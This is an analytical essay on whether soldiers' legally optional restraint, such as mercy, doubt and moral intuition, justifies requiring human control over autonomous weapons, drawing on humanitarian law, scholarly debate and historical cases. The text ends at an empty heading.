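# Soldiers' restraint beyond the law as a reason to keep humans in decisions to use force

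## The argument and the terms it needs

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight once an armed conflict has begun. It permits them to attack lawful targets, meaning people or objects that may legally be attacked in the circumstances, but does not oblige them to. Soldiers can therefore hold fire when they could legally shoot, and sometimes they do, for example out of pity or because something about the shot feels wrong. Since 2012, human rights lawyers and campaigners have cited this restraint in the debate over military artificial intelligence. They argue that a machine could obey the law perfectly and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared, and that this is a reason to keep humans in decisions to use force.

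The argument bears on a choice that any government faces before it fields a machine that takes part in killing. The government can set an outcome standard, which means measuring the machine's results and approving it if they are good enough. Or it can set a procedural requirement, which means a person must take a specified part in the decision to attack, whatever the results. The best-known procedural requirement is meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real influence over the use of force, though authors differ on when and how. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to act now to preserve such control.

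### The machines

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, uses this definition, which the US Department of Defense and leading critics of such weapons already shared. The report explains that automatic systems, such as household appliances, operate in structured and predictable settings, while autonomous systems operate in open environments, where their behaviour may be hard to predict. The word "autonomous" does not imply free will, and people still program the weapon's goals and decide to activate it. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give the standard example of a drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies targets by algorithm and fires a missile at them.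 People designed the drone and sent it there, but nobody chooses the particular person it hits.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Armed forces already use such systems, and commentators usually discuss their use in the war in Gaza. Shany and Shereshevsky wrote that fully autonomous weapons were still largely a thing of the future.

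A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that plans and carries out tasks in several steps. Its classification depends on how much it may do before a person has to act. It is a decision-support system if it assembles a list of targets for an officer to approve, but it forms part of an autonomous weapon if it can also launch the attack with no further human step.

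### What an outcome standard measures

Take any encounter in which a machine could attack someone. Either an attack there would be unlawful or it would be lawful. Write N for the unlawful case, A for the event that the machine attacks, and t for the threshold that the government sets. The outcome standard is then:

P(N and A) = P(N) × P(A | N) < t

Here P(A | N) is the probability that the machine attacks, given that attacking would break the law. The formula does not include P(A | not N), the probability that the machine attacks, given that attacking would be lawful. A machine that attacks every lawful target therefore gets the same score as one that attacks half of them, provided that they make the same number of unlawful attacks.

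The argument is entirely about that missing quantity. Discretionary restraint means declining or softening an attack that the law and one's orders would allow. The legal minimum is the least restraint a fighter can show without breaking IHL. A machine that showed only this minimum would never attack when N holds, so P(A | N) = 0, and would always attack when N does not hold, so P(A | not N) = 1. An outcome standard, however strict, cannot be used to distinguish this machine from a more lenient one.

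An invented example shows how much restraint a test of lawfulness can miss. Soldiers have 1,000 encounters, 900 with lawful targets and 100 with civilians whom nobody may attack. They unlawfully shoot 20 of the civilians, fire on 855 of the lawful targets and let the other 45 go. A machine in their place shoots 5 civilians and all 900 lawful targets. If the test allows unlawful shootings in at most 1 percent of encounters, the machine passes at 0.5 percent, and the soldiers would have failed at 2 percent. The machine shoots 15 fewer civilians than the soldiers, but it also shoots 45 people whom the soldiers let go, and the test does not count those shootings.

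Some sensible-sounding measures penalize restraint instead of just ignoring it. Suppose the government counts unlawful attacks as a share of all attacks. The machine's rate is then 5 in 905, or 0.55 percent. If the same machine were as lenient as the soldiers, still shooting 5 civilians but letting 45 lawful targets go, its rate would rise to 5 in 860, or 0.58 percent. Its record would look worse because each lawful attack it forgoes reduces the total number of attacks.

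A government might prefer to compare machines with people instead of using a fixed threshold. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns imagined a comparison modelled on the Turing test, in which experts look at the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. Machines that consistently match or beat people would count as targeting properly, although he thought they should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier does. Taken literally, this test might reveal the machine's lack of restraint, since experts who saw the full record could recognise the machine because it never spared anyone. But Heyns judged "proper targeting" by compliance with IHL, so the 45 people would again not affect the result.

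### The six premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.
2. People sometimes decline such attacks.
3. That restraint is worth keeping.
4. A system held only to an outcome standard will not show it.
5. Nobody can adequately write the restraint into the standard.
6. A human role in the decision preserves it.

Therefore, governments should require a human role.

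Lawyers hardly dispute premise 1. For premise 2, historians need to establish whether soldiers hold fire, how often and why. Premise 3 is harder because people hold it on two different grounds. One is that restraint spares lives, and anyone who relies on this has to count the cruelty that comes with human discretion as well as the mercy. The other is that it matters that a person was free not to shoot, even if the same number of people die. The two grounds need different evidence, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

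The formula above does not fully support premise 4. It shows only that an outcome standard gives a manufacturer no reason to build in restraint, and a machine might hold back anyway. Heyns himself noted in the UN report that a robot, because it has no life to protect, could move closer to an unknown person and fire only when fired upon. A machine with that setting would let many lawful targets go, for reasons unrelated to mercy. So the premise is partly a forecast of what armies will ask for and what companies will sell them.

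If premise 5 is false, the way to fix a bad standard is to replace it with a better one, and the case for a human role fails or at least needs other support. Shany and Shereshevsky partly accept this. They grant that a machine able to follow IHL and also hold fire as people do would weaken their case, but add that few states show any sign of planning one.

Premise 6 depends on what the human does. Someone who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds without looking at them preserves very little restraint. The main authors disagree on how much human involvement is enough. Shany and Shereshevsky require that an operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Heyns would accept a person programming the machine beforehand, as long as people can also override it and events move slowly enough for them to do so in practice.

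### Where the argument comes from

In its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It focused on the danger to civilians and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, but it also warned that the weapons would lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". The argument developed from this idea of a non-legal check, but this version is too narrow. IHL already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so a further check on killing them mostly reinforces the law. Discretionary restraint matters most for people whose deaths the law may permit, namely enemy fighters and civilians who would be killed incidentally in a lawful attack.

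Heyns took that step the following year, in the 2013 report, when he asked whether it is acceptable to use autonomous weapons against anyone at all, "including enemy fighters", even if they complied with IHL and saved lives on average. In paragraph 97, the passage that later writers built on, he wrote that soldiers bring a capacity for depravity to war but that some of them also show grace and compassion. He feared replacing them with machines that would meet the standards set for people but "lack the capacity to rise above those minimum standards".

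That passage is less tidy than the six premises. It follows a reflection on the two world wars, after which leaders who had taken the central military decisions founded the United Nations to prevent another. Heyns worried that societies whose machines do the killing would stop learning from its consequences and would give up on "hope for a better world". This claim is about change over generations, so its truth doesn't depend on how often soldiers spare people in the field. He recommended that states declare national moratoria while they worked out a common policy, a milder step than a ban.

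In the 2017 article, Heyns argued that force in war currently has to pass two thresholds. It must be legal, and a human must judge it necessary and warranted in that particular case. A soldier who holds fire at the second threshold thinks, in Heyns's phrase, "It's lawful, but it's awful". Autonomous weapons remove this second threshold. If someone can calibrate them to use force "to the full extent that the law allows", people will die whom a soldier would have spared.

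Much of the argument depends on that "if". Heyns gave only one reason to expect such a calibration, a parenthetical remark that the weapons market may dictate it, and he gave no evidence about what buyers want. He was more persuasive on why the decision should wait for the particular case. He compared autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Human rights bodies reject such laws because they leave the judge no room to find that a particular defendant should live. Likewise, a weapon's programmer decides about people he has never seen in situations he can only imagine. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge deals with a helpless prisoner and a soldier often deals with someone who may shoot back. But it does show why someone might want a procedural requirement whatever the error rate,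 since a mandatory death sentence would remain objectionable even if everyone it condemned were guilty.

Part of this thinking entered an official interpretation of the right to life in paragraph 65 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018). The Committee is the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It wrote that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment raises difficult legal and ethical questions", and that states should not develop and operate them unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The Committee did not call for a ban or mention a freedom to spare lawful targets, and it left open what follows from the weapons' lack of compassion and judgment.

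The Committee's text is not independent support for Heyns, who was one of its members. It is also not independent of the fullest recent statement of the argument, because a United Nations (2016) record of the drafting lists Shany as rapporteur, the member responsible for steering the text. Since these documents come from such a small circle, their agreement counts for less than their number would suggest.

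### If machines obey the law better than people do

The six premises do not include the claim that machines break the law more often than soldiers do. Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that machines will comply as well as people or better, and hold that a strong case against them remains. Many other objections to autonomous weapons depend on machines performing badly, such as by mistaking a farmer for a fighter or misjudging how many civilian deaths an attack can justify, and engineers may eventually fix those faults. Greater competence could even widen the gap in restraint between machines and soldiers, because a force of accurate machines might attack every lawful target, all the time, while human forces attack selectively, partly because people choose to.

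The dignity objection is easy to confuse with the argument from restraint because neither depends on error rates. In a later report that Common Dreams quotes, Human Rights Watch maintained that concerns about human dignity would remain even if autonomous weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes". The dignity objection is about how a person dies and would apply even to someone whom any soldier would also have shot, whereas the argument from restraint is about people who would have lived because a soldier held fire.

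Insisting on a person does cause more harm as machines improve. In the invented figures above, keeping the soldiers means that 15 more civilians are shot. Heyns admitted that a prohibition could cost lives, but replied that human rights law also forbids torture in cases where torture might save them. In the 2013 report he had called the matter "an overriding consideration" that no level of technical competence could outweigh. The comparison with torture assumes the point in dispute. Torture wrongs its victim whoever carries it out, whereas a soldier could legally have killed the lawful target of an autonomous weapon in the same situation.

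Shany and Shereshevsky make a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They allow that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh the loss of human choice, but they ask a state to make that case before it deploys the weapon, preferably in the legal review that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The state would have to show that the gain in compliance is large enough to make up for the restraint a person might have shown.

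## What the law of war permits and what it leaves to choice

Lawyers agree that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them (premise 1), but they disagree about where the permission stops. The disagreement matters because a soldier who spares someone the law already protects has only obeyed the law.

### Lawful targets

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction, warring parties must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only military targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by doing everything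 feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. If they remain unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is.

These rules do not forbid all killing of civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons against the charge that they are inherently indiscriminate, points out that attackers may proceed knowing that civilians will die. The target must be military, and the attackers must have kept the harm proportionate and as low as feasible. A commander who calls off such an attack to spare the civilians shows discretionary restraint.

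Enemy fighters have much less protection. Apart from medical and religious personnel, members of the armed forces are generally lawful targets until they are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Under Article 41 of the Protocol, a person is *hors de combat* if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A wound alone does not protect a fighter, so a badly injured man who keeps firing remains a lawful target.

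Article 41 covers people whom an attacker should recognise as *hors de combat*, which depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker. An infantryman clearing a trench can see a wounded man and hear him scream, but a pilot usually cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. An army that replaced infantry with remote machines might therefore kill more helpless people without breaking the rule.

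Outside these exceptions, a fighter's status makes him a lawful target whatever he is doing, even if he is asleep, eating or bathing. Sean Watts explains in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* that, under the classical view, the law presumes that killing a combatant is militarily necessary, so the attacker does not have to show it in each case. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, describe this as authority to use lethal force as a first resort.

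### Permission without a duty

Nothing in these rules obliges anyone to attack, which Shany and Shereshevsky think reflects the purpose of IHL. They see each permission to kill as a compromise with a situation in which the ordinary ban on violence has already broken down. Because the parties may choose how far to use their permissions, war can remain exceptional, and following the rules does not lead to total war against every lawful target. In their view, a force of autonomous weapons that used every permission would depart from the law's humanitarian ethos without necessarily breaking any rule. Proportionality applies to each attack, and no rule caps the number of enemy soldiers a party may kill.

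Their description of the rules is sound, but the ethos of restraint is harder to establish. A permission does not by itself imply that people should use it sparingly. For example, a law that lets shops open on Sundays does not imply that a shop is wrong to open every Sunday.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the first international agreement to ban a particular weapon in war, gives mixed support for restraint. Its preamble states that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, which suggests that killing is never an end in itself. But it adds that disabling "the greatest possible number of men" is enough for this purpose, and a force that attacked every lawful target would be pursuing that aim.

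The argument is stronger as a point about practice. The states that wrote these rules had armies of people who got tired, ran short of ammunition and were sometimes reluctant to shoot. The same permissions could lead to far more killing if machines used all of them, and the drafters had little reason to consider that possibility.

### Killing someone who could be captured

The ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* mainly concerned when civilians lose their protection by joining in hostilities. In Section IX, the ICRC also wrote that attackers may use no more force against any lawful target than a legitimate military aim makes "actually necessary" in the situation they face.

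The treaties ban certain weapons and tactics but do not otherwise expressly regulate how much force attackers may use against a lawful target. The ICRC filled this gap with two general principles. Military necessity permits only the force needed to make the enemy submit as soon as possible, with the least loss of life and resources. Humanity forbids suffering, injury and destruction not needed for a legitimate military purpose. One of the ICRC's examples is an insurgent commander who leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-held territory. He remains a lawful target, but government forces may be able to arrest him without lethal force.

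The ICRC kept this restriction narrow. It denied that there is a duty to capture regardless of the circumstances, and it did not ask forces to accept extra risk to take an armed enemy alive. It expected the two principles to add little to the specific rules in large battles between organised armies, and to matter most where a force controls the area and its operation resembles policing.

W. Hays Parks, a US military lawyer who had taken part in the expert meetings, rejected section IX in an article subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". According to Watts, Parks thought that the ICRC had brought standards from human rights law and policing into a field with its own rules. Parks also argued that rifle rounds often fail to disable a person, so soldiers usually need overwhelming force to be sure of stopping an enemy. Soldiers who pause to consider gentler options may be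 killed. This is a strong objection to a duty to wound instead of kill. It is weaker against a duty that applies only when soldiers can capture someone at no added risk, although soldiers may find it hard to know when that is so.

Ryan Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, defended a limited duty on a different legal basis, arguing that the 1977 Protocol itself forbids manifestly unnecessary killing. In one of his examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the head, though the soldiers could easily seize him. In another, an enemy fighter with a handgun is hiding at the bottom of a well, without food or a rope. The platoon above is in no hurry, but its officer has grenades dropped into the well. In Goodman's view, the law forbids killing in cases such as those where capture would be equally effective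 and would not endanger the attackers. He explained in a piece for Lawfare that he was not proposing a general duty to try to capture people.

Goodman relied on two provisions of the 1977 Protocol. Article 35(2) prohibits methods of warfare that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which he took to include unnecessary deaths. He also relied on the wording of Article 41, which protects anyone who "is in the power" of the enemy and can therefore include people whom nobody has yet seized. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war had instead protected people who had been "captured", and its 1949 successor those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats a defenceless enemy as *hors de combat* whether or not he has laid down his arms.

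The evidence for the duty has gaps, some of which Goodman admits. Article 35(2) is the only treaty provision that explicitly supports it. The Protocol expressly requires attackers to choose the military objective that endangers civilians least, but it has no equivalent rule for combatants. Armies often capture people when they can, but critics attribute this to policy. Goodman answers that the critics have not produced examples of contrary practice either.

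The drafting history is also ambiguous. A 1973 draft of the article would have protected anyone who "no longer has any means of defence", but the final text omits those words. Goodman thinks the broader phrase about being in the enemy's power covers the same people. That is plausible, but the drafters may have dropped the words as a concession to a few states that had opposed them.

Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) challenged Goodman's use of sources on Article 35. Meyrowitz, a scholar Goodman had cited, was writing about weapons that make a wounded soldier's death inevitable after the battle, not about a choice to kill instead of capture. The objection matters because the ban on unnecessary suffering began as a rule about weapons, and Goodman's reading depends heavily on the Protocol's extension of that ban to methods of warfare.

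The two sides are closer on actual cases than on the law. Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, denied that IHL contains any duty to wound or capture, but he would treat fighters who have been "effectively captured" as *hors de combat*. He would therefore often reach the same result as Goodman, perhaps even in the case of the commander in the shower. The ICRC recorded a similar overlap among its experts. Some insisted that there is no duty to capture, but none claimed that a soldier may lawfully kill when there is manifestly no military need. Corn and colleagues go further and reject a duty to capture even when capture would pose no meaningful risk.

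If the duty exists, some of what looks like mercy is only compliance with the law. In the invented example from the previous section, soldiers held fire on 45 of 900 lawful targets, while a machine shot all 900 and also 5 of the 100 civilians. Suppose that 10 of those 45 people were helpless and easy to capture. On Goodman's view, killing them would have been unlawful, so the soldiers showed discretionary restraint toward only the other 35. The machine's unlawful shootings rise from 5 to 15 in 1,000 encounters, or 1.5 percent, and it now fails the 1 percent test. A higher legal minimum therefore leaves less to discretion, but it also means that an outcome standard covers more of what the machine does wrong.

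Some well-known stories of restraint could be reclassified in this way. Shany and Shereshevsky draw on cases the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected, in which soldiers declined to shoot an enemy. They acknowledge that in several of these cases, such as that of a man swimming in a river, the enemy posed no immediate threat and the soldiers could easily have captured him. But an enemy soldier seen across a front line, whom nobody could safely reach, is a lawful target on both Goodman's view and Parks's, so a soldier who spares him goes beyond the law.

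### The Martens clause

Lawyers who want more restraint than the treaties require often cite the Martens clause, which first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899 and is now also in the 1977 Protocol. In cases the treaties do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It rules out the argument that a practice must be lawful because no treaty prohibits it, and the ICRC cited it for that purpose in section IX. Scholars disagree about whether it has any further legal effect.

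Shany and Shereshevsky explain how the clause might support a requirement of human control. No treaty clearly permits or prohibits autonomous weapons, so an interpreter could fill the gap with the principle of humanity, which they think includes the freedom not to shoot in war. But they are wary of this approach. Lawyers commonly assume that general principles do not create new duties by themselves, and section IX, which used the same method, was widely rejected. An interpreter could also read military necessity just as broadly, for example to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer new treaty rules. Within existing law, they find human rights law a firmer basis than IHL, though they doubt that states will accept it.

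They think they have an advantage over the ICRC because nobody disputes that IHL is permissive, in the sense that it does not require attacks. The advantage is limited, because it is a further step to say that the law requires a person to be in a position to decline them. The Martens clause allows a lawyer to propose that step, but it does not show that states have accepted it.

### A legal duty to exercise discretion

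Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, go further and argue that existing law already obliges an attacker to exercise discretion. Lieblich (2016) presented the argument to a UN meeting of experts in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. Many modern wars pit a powerful state against armed groups in places where no effective government protects civilians. He argues that the attacking state then has a kind of executive power over individuals, much like a government agency at home. Administrative law forbids officials to bind themselves in advance to a fixed policy, because they must consider each case in light of their power's purpose and the interests of those affected. Lieblich finds a counterpart in Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads it as a duty to keep exercising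 discretion until the last moment before firing.

An autonomous weapon would breach this duty because its algorithms settle the decision beforehand. Lieblich argues that the deploying commander's discretion is not enough. If commanders cannot predict what the weapon will do, they have not properly considered the people it attacks. If they can predict it exactly, he thinks the weapon must be too simple to apply IHL.

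If Lieblich and Benvenisti are right, the law already requires someone to consider the particular case, though not to be merciful. Governments would not need the argument from restraint to justify this procedural requirement.

The claim is weakest for enemy fighters, who matter most to the argument from restraint, because Article 57 requires constant care for civilians and does not mention combatants. Lieblich responds that the usual moral reason for allowing attacks on combatants is that they are presumed to be threatening, so an attacker must keep at least some discretion to judge whether they are. He concedes that this challenge to status-based targeting may describe what the law should be rather than what it is.

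Lieblich's dilemma about commanders is also too simple. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of missiles that home in on radar signals. These missiles are simple and predictable, and a commander can use them lawfully in suitable places. Lieblich also limited his claim to machines that lack human-like metacognition, roughly the ability to reflect on their own thinking. He describes algorithms as fixing each decision in advance, which fits language-model agents less well because they can revise their plans in response to new information.

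Shany and Shereshevsky also find it unclear what morally separates programmers' decision to enable a weapon to carry out a lawful attack from a soldier's decision to carry out the same attack. Military orders make the problem worse. The philosopher Joseph Raz analysed orders as exclusionary reasons, meaning reasons not to act on one's own weighing of the case. A gunner told to shell a set of coordinates does not usually consider the interests of the people there, and the law expects him to refuse only a manifestly unlawful order. If discretion at headquarters is enough for the gunner's attack, Lieblich and Benvenisti need to explain why it is not enough for a machine's. One difference is that the gunner may still refuse for reasons of conscience, but administrative law does not require him to.

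A soldier may face punishment for refusing to attack. IHL leaves warring parties free not to attack, but a state can take that freedom away from its own soldiers by ordering them to. The US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime, in the presence of the enemy, to wilfully fail to do one's utmost to destroy enemy troops whom one has a duty to destroy. Discretionary restraint covers only what orders allow, so it excludes sparing a lawful target against such an order. A soldier's freedom not to attack therefore depends on commanders as well as on IHL.

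## Mercy, doubt and moral intuition as reasons to hold fire

Soldiers who are free to hold fire do so for different reasons, and the case for keeping people in the decision depends on the reason. Mercy means choosing to spare someone a soldier may lawfully kill, out of concern for that person. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) defines it almost as narrowly, leaving out the broader sense of helping people who are needy or suffering. Doubt means holding back because the facts may not be what they seem. Moral intuition is the judgment that a shot would be wrong, made before one can say why.

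Better information affects these three reasons for holding fire differently. Suppose a soldier has a man in his sights, and a perfectly reliable source confirms that the man is an enemy fighter. If the soldier was holding back out of doubt, he no longer has a reason to wait. If he was being merciful, the news changes nothing, because he already believed the man was a fighter. If he was acting on intuition, the effect depends on what prompted the intuition.

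Mercy and doubt also have different effects on results under an outcome standard. Mercy lowers P(A | not N), the probability of attacking when an attack would be lawful, but does not change the number of unlawful attacks. Doubt reduces both lawful and unlawful attacks, because a soldier in doubt does not know whether an attack would be lawful. A manufacturer whose product must pass a test of unlawful harm therefore has some reason to build in doubt, but none to build in mercy.

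### Mercy and the "naked soldiers"

Shany and Shereshevsky quote a story by George Orwell, who fought on the republican side in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier, probably carrying a message, jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but he held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The runner was a lawful target, and nobody could have captured him safely.

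Walzer tells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* along with four others, all from soldiers' own writings. The poet Wilfred Owen wrote to his brother in 1917 that nobody in his unit offered to shoot a German who ran towards them with his head down and arms stretched out, because he looked too funny. Robert Graves, another British officer of the First World War, saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan told one of his men to scare off a German who was wandering across their line of fire at sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, was aiming at an Austrian officer when the Austrian lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and he did not shoot.

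Only some of these are acts of mercy. Graves avoided an unpleasant task, but he did not spare the German. Owen's comrades may just have been waiting for an order, and they soon took the man prisoner. Lussu reasoned that killing a lone man who suspected nothing was murder, unlike leading a hundred men against another hundred. That judgment of the act is closer to moral intuition than to pity, although Lussu could give a reason for it. Orwell and Trevelyan fit the definition best, although Orwell also had his bad aim as a reason not to shoot.

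Walzer thinks the law allowed these soldiers to shoot and that shooting would have been justified. In his account, an enemy cuts himself off from ordinary human relations when he tries to kill. Peaceful acts such as bathing or smoking let the attacker see him as a man again, but they do not restore his immunity. Armies train and arm soldiers and require them to fight, so a soldier remains open to attack even while thinking of home. Walzer therefore calls the refusals "more passionate than principled" and treats them as acts of kindness.

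Shany and Shereshevsky use the same stories to make a point about choice. They stress that the soldiers could step outside the role war had given them, even on a whim. Whether Orwell felt pity makes little difference to that argument, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims that people bring mercy to war, because Graves had the same freedom as Orwell and the German in the bath was still shot.

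### Moral intuition and the girl with the goats

In the spring of 2004, Paul Scharre was hiding with a US Army sniper team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the team, often glancing at them. After she left, Taliban fighters arrived and a firefight began. Scharre concludes in *Army of None* that she had been spotting for the fighters and that killing her would have been legal but wrong. When the soldiers later discussed what they would do differently next time, nobody suggested shooting her, and nobody needed to cite the law, a moral principle or empathy to rule it out.

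The soldiers never discussed killing the girl, because their moral sense ruled it out from the start. This was not mercy, since nobody considered killing her and then relented.

Whether the law permitted the shot is less clear than Scharre suggests. The girl was a lawful target only while she was taking a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC applied three tests to the act: whether it is likely to do enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether its purpose is to support one side against the other. The person's state of mind hardly matters, so even children below the minimum recruitment age of 15 and civilians forced to take part may lose protection. The ICRC made an exception for people totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. A small child who watches soldiers and reports on them knows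 more than that driver, but she may not understand that her report will bring men to kill them.

In an article that the Royal Society of Canada republished, the legal scholar René Provost accepts that children can be lawful targets but argues for stricter conditions. He would treat childhood itself as a reason to doubt that someone may be attacked, so attackers would need clearer evidence than for an adult. Even with that evidence, they would have to use the least harmful means available. A child who runs at soldiers while firing a rifle could still be a lawful target. To justify attacking a uniformed child asleep against a tree, the attacker would have to show that the attack offered a specific military advantage and that there was no less harmful way to gain it. Birhane (2021) also argues that the tests should apply differently to children.

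Provost presents much of this as a proposal, so it doesn't prove that Scharre misread the law. But if Provost is right, killing the girl would probably have been illegal. She was unarmed, several adult soldiers were nearby, and a farmer had already spotted the team, so seizing her would have revealed little.

Another difficulty is that the soldiers did not recognise the sound of the girl's radio while she circled them. They took its chirping for her whistling to the goats and realised their mistake only later. A 2019 retelling by Stanford News omits this mistake and says the team soon realised that she was reporting by radio. In the book, the soldiers were suspicious but lacked the best evidence against her while she was in front of them, so the law may have required them to hold fire. Their later discussion better supports the argument from restraint, because by then they knew about the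 radio and still did not consider shooting her.

Other people share the team's reaction. *Targeting child soldiers*, a commentary on the same legal problem, reports that people at a conference seemed to think it legal to target child soldiers but immoral except in actual combat or perhaps self-defence. The author was uneasy about separating law from morality in this way. Such wide agreement is some evidence that there is a good reason for the intuition. In the girl's case, the reason is plainly that a five-year-old is not responsible for the war or for her part in it.

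The same reaction can be a poor guide when a child is dangerous. Provost describes a squad of British soldiers in Sierra Leone who hesitated to fire on a group made up mostly of armed children. The group took the soldiers prisoner and held them for two weeks. Their hesitation may have been decent, but it did not keep the children safe, because special forces ended the captivity by attacking the group and killing between 25 and 150 of its members.

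Quick judgments can also push soldiers towards shooting. Heller (2023), who criticises the assumption that people read others better than machines do, describes an experiment with American military cadets. The cadets saw a man's face, then a brief image of a man holding a gun or a harmless object such as a drill, and had to decide at once whether to shoot. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Relying on quick responses could therefore protect an Afghan girl but endanger her father.

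### Doubt the law requires and doubt beyond it

The law requires some of the restraint that soldiers show when in doubt. Under Article 50(1) of the First Additional Protocol, they must give a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt, because such a person "shall be considered" a civilian. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* notes that the choice of "considered" over "presumed" was deliberate. It argues that states generally accept the rule as customary law, which binds them whether or not they have joined the Protocol, but that their practice is not entirely consistent and the rule's exact scope is unclear.

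The article does not specify how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, soldiers could almost never fire at someone out of uniform, so they need some threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the law requires an attacker to be at least 80 percent sure that someone is a fighter, and that a cautious soldier wants to be 95 percent sure. The law forbids her to shoot if she is 70 percent sure, but allows it if she is 90 percent sure, so holding fire in the second case is discretionary restraint.

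How sure she should want to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter, C the cost of killing a civilian, and F the cost of letting a fighter go. Shooting then has the lower expected cost only if:

(1 − p) × C < p × F, or equivalently p > C / (C + F)

If killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold for firing is 19/20, or 95 percent certainty that the target is a fighter. A soldier who is only 90 percent sure about each of ten people therefore spares all ten, of whom on average nine will be fighters and one will be a civilian.

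She would get credit for one of those ten people under an outcome standard that counts civilian deaths, but might get none under one that counts only unlawful attacks, because not every honest mistake is unlawful.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is a famous case of doubt, although it was not a decision to spare a lawful target. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite system signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to report launches to his superiors. As Scharre retells it, Petrov found it strange that a surprise attack would involve only five missiles, and the operators of ground-based radars told him they saw nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

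The formula helps explain why Petrov, who thought the odds were even, did not report an attack. With p at 0.5, reporting an attack makes sense only if missing a real one would be worse than reporting a false one. He had reason to think a false report would be worse, because it could start a nuclear war, while a Soviet response could not stop missiles already in flight.

Petrov judged that a warning was probably wrong, or at least too uncertain to act on. He was not refusing to fire on a lawful target, and he might have reported the launches if the radars had confirmed them. His story is evidence of a person's ability to catch a machine's error, but not of mercy. People also admire his doubt partly because the warning turned out to be false, whereas Orwell's mercy needed no later discovery to justify it.

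Having a person make the decision does not guarantee enough doubt. In 1988 the captain of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Heller cites an analysis by Chien Wen Chia, who thought the captain had tentatively judged the aircraft hostile and then disregarded the possibility that it was civilian, although this had occurred to his crew more than once. Like Petrov, he had little time to interpret uncertain signs of an attack.

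People may also require different levels of certainty before shooting different targets. Heller describes experiments in which participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot Black and white men holding guns or ordinary objects. The target's race did not affect how well they could tell a gun from a phone, but they required less certainty before shooting a Black man. Exhaustion can weaken doubt too. In another study Heller cites, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Such an order conflicts with the doubt that the law requires, so these cadets did not meet even the legal minimum.

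### Other reasons for not shooting

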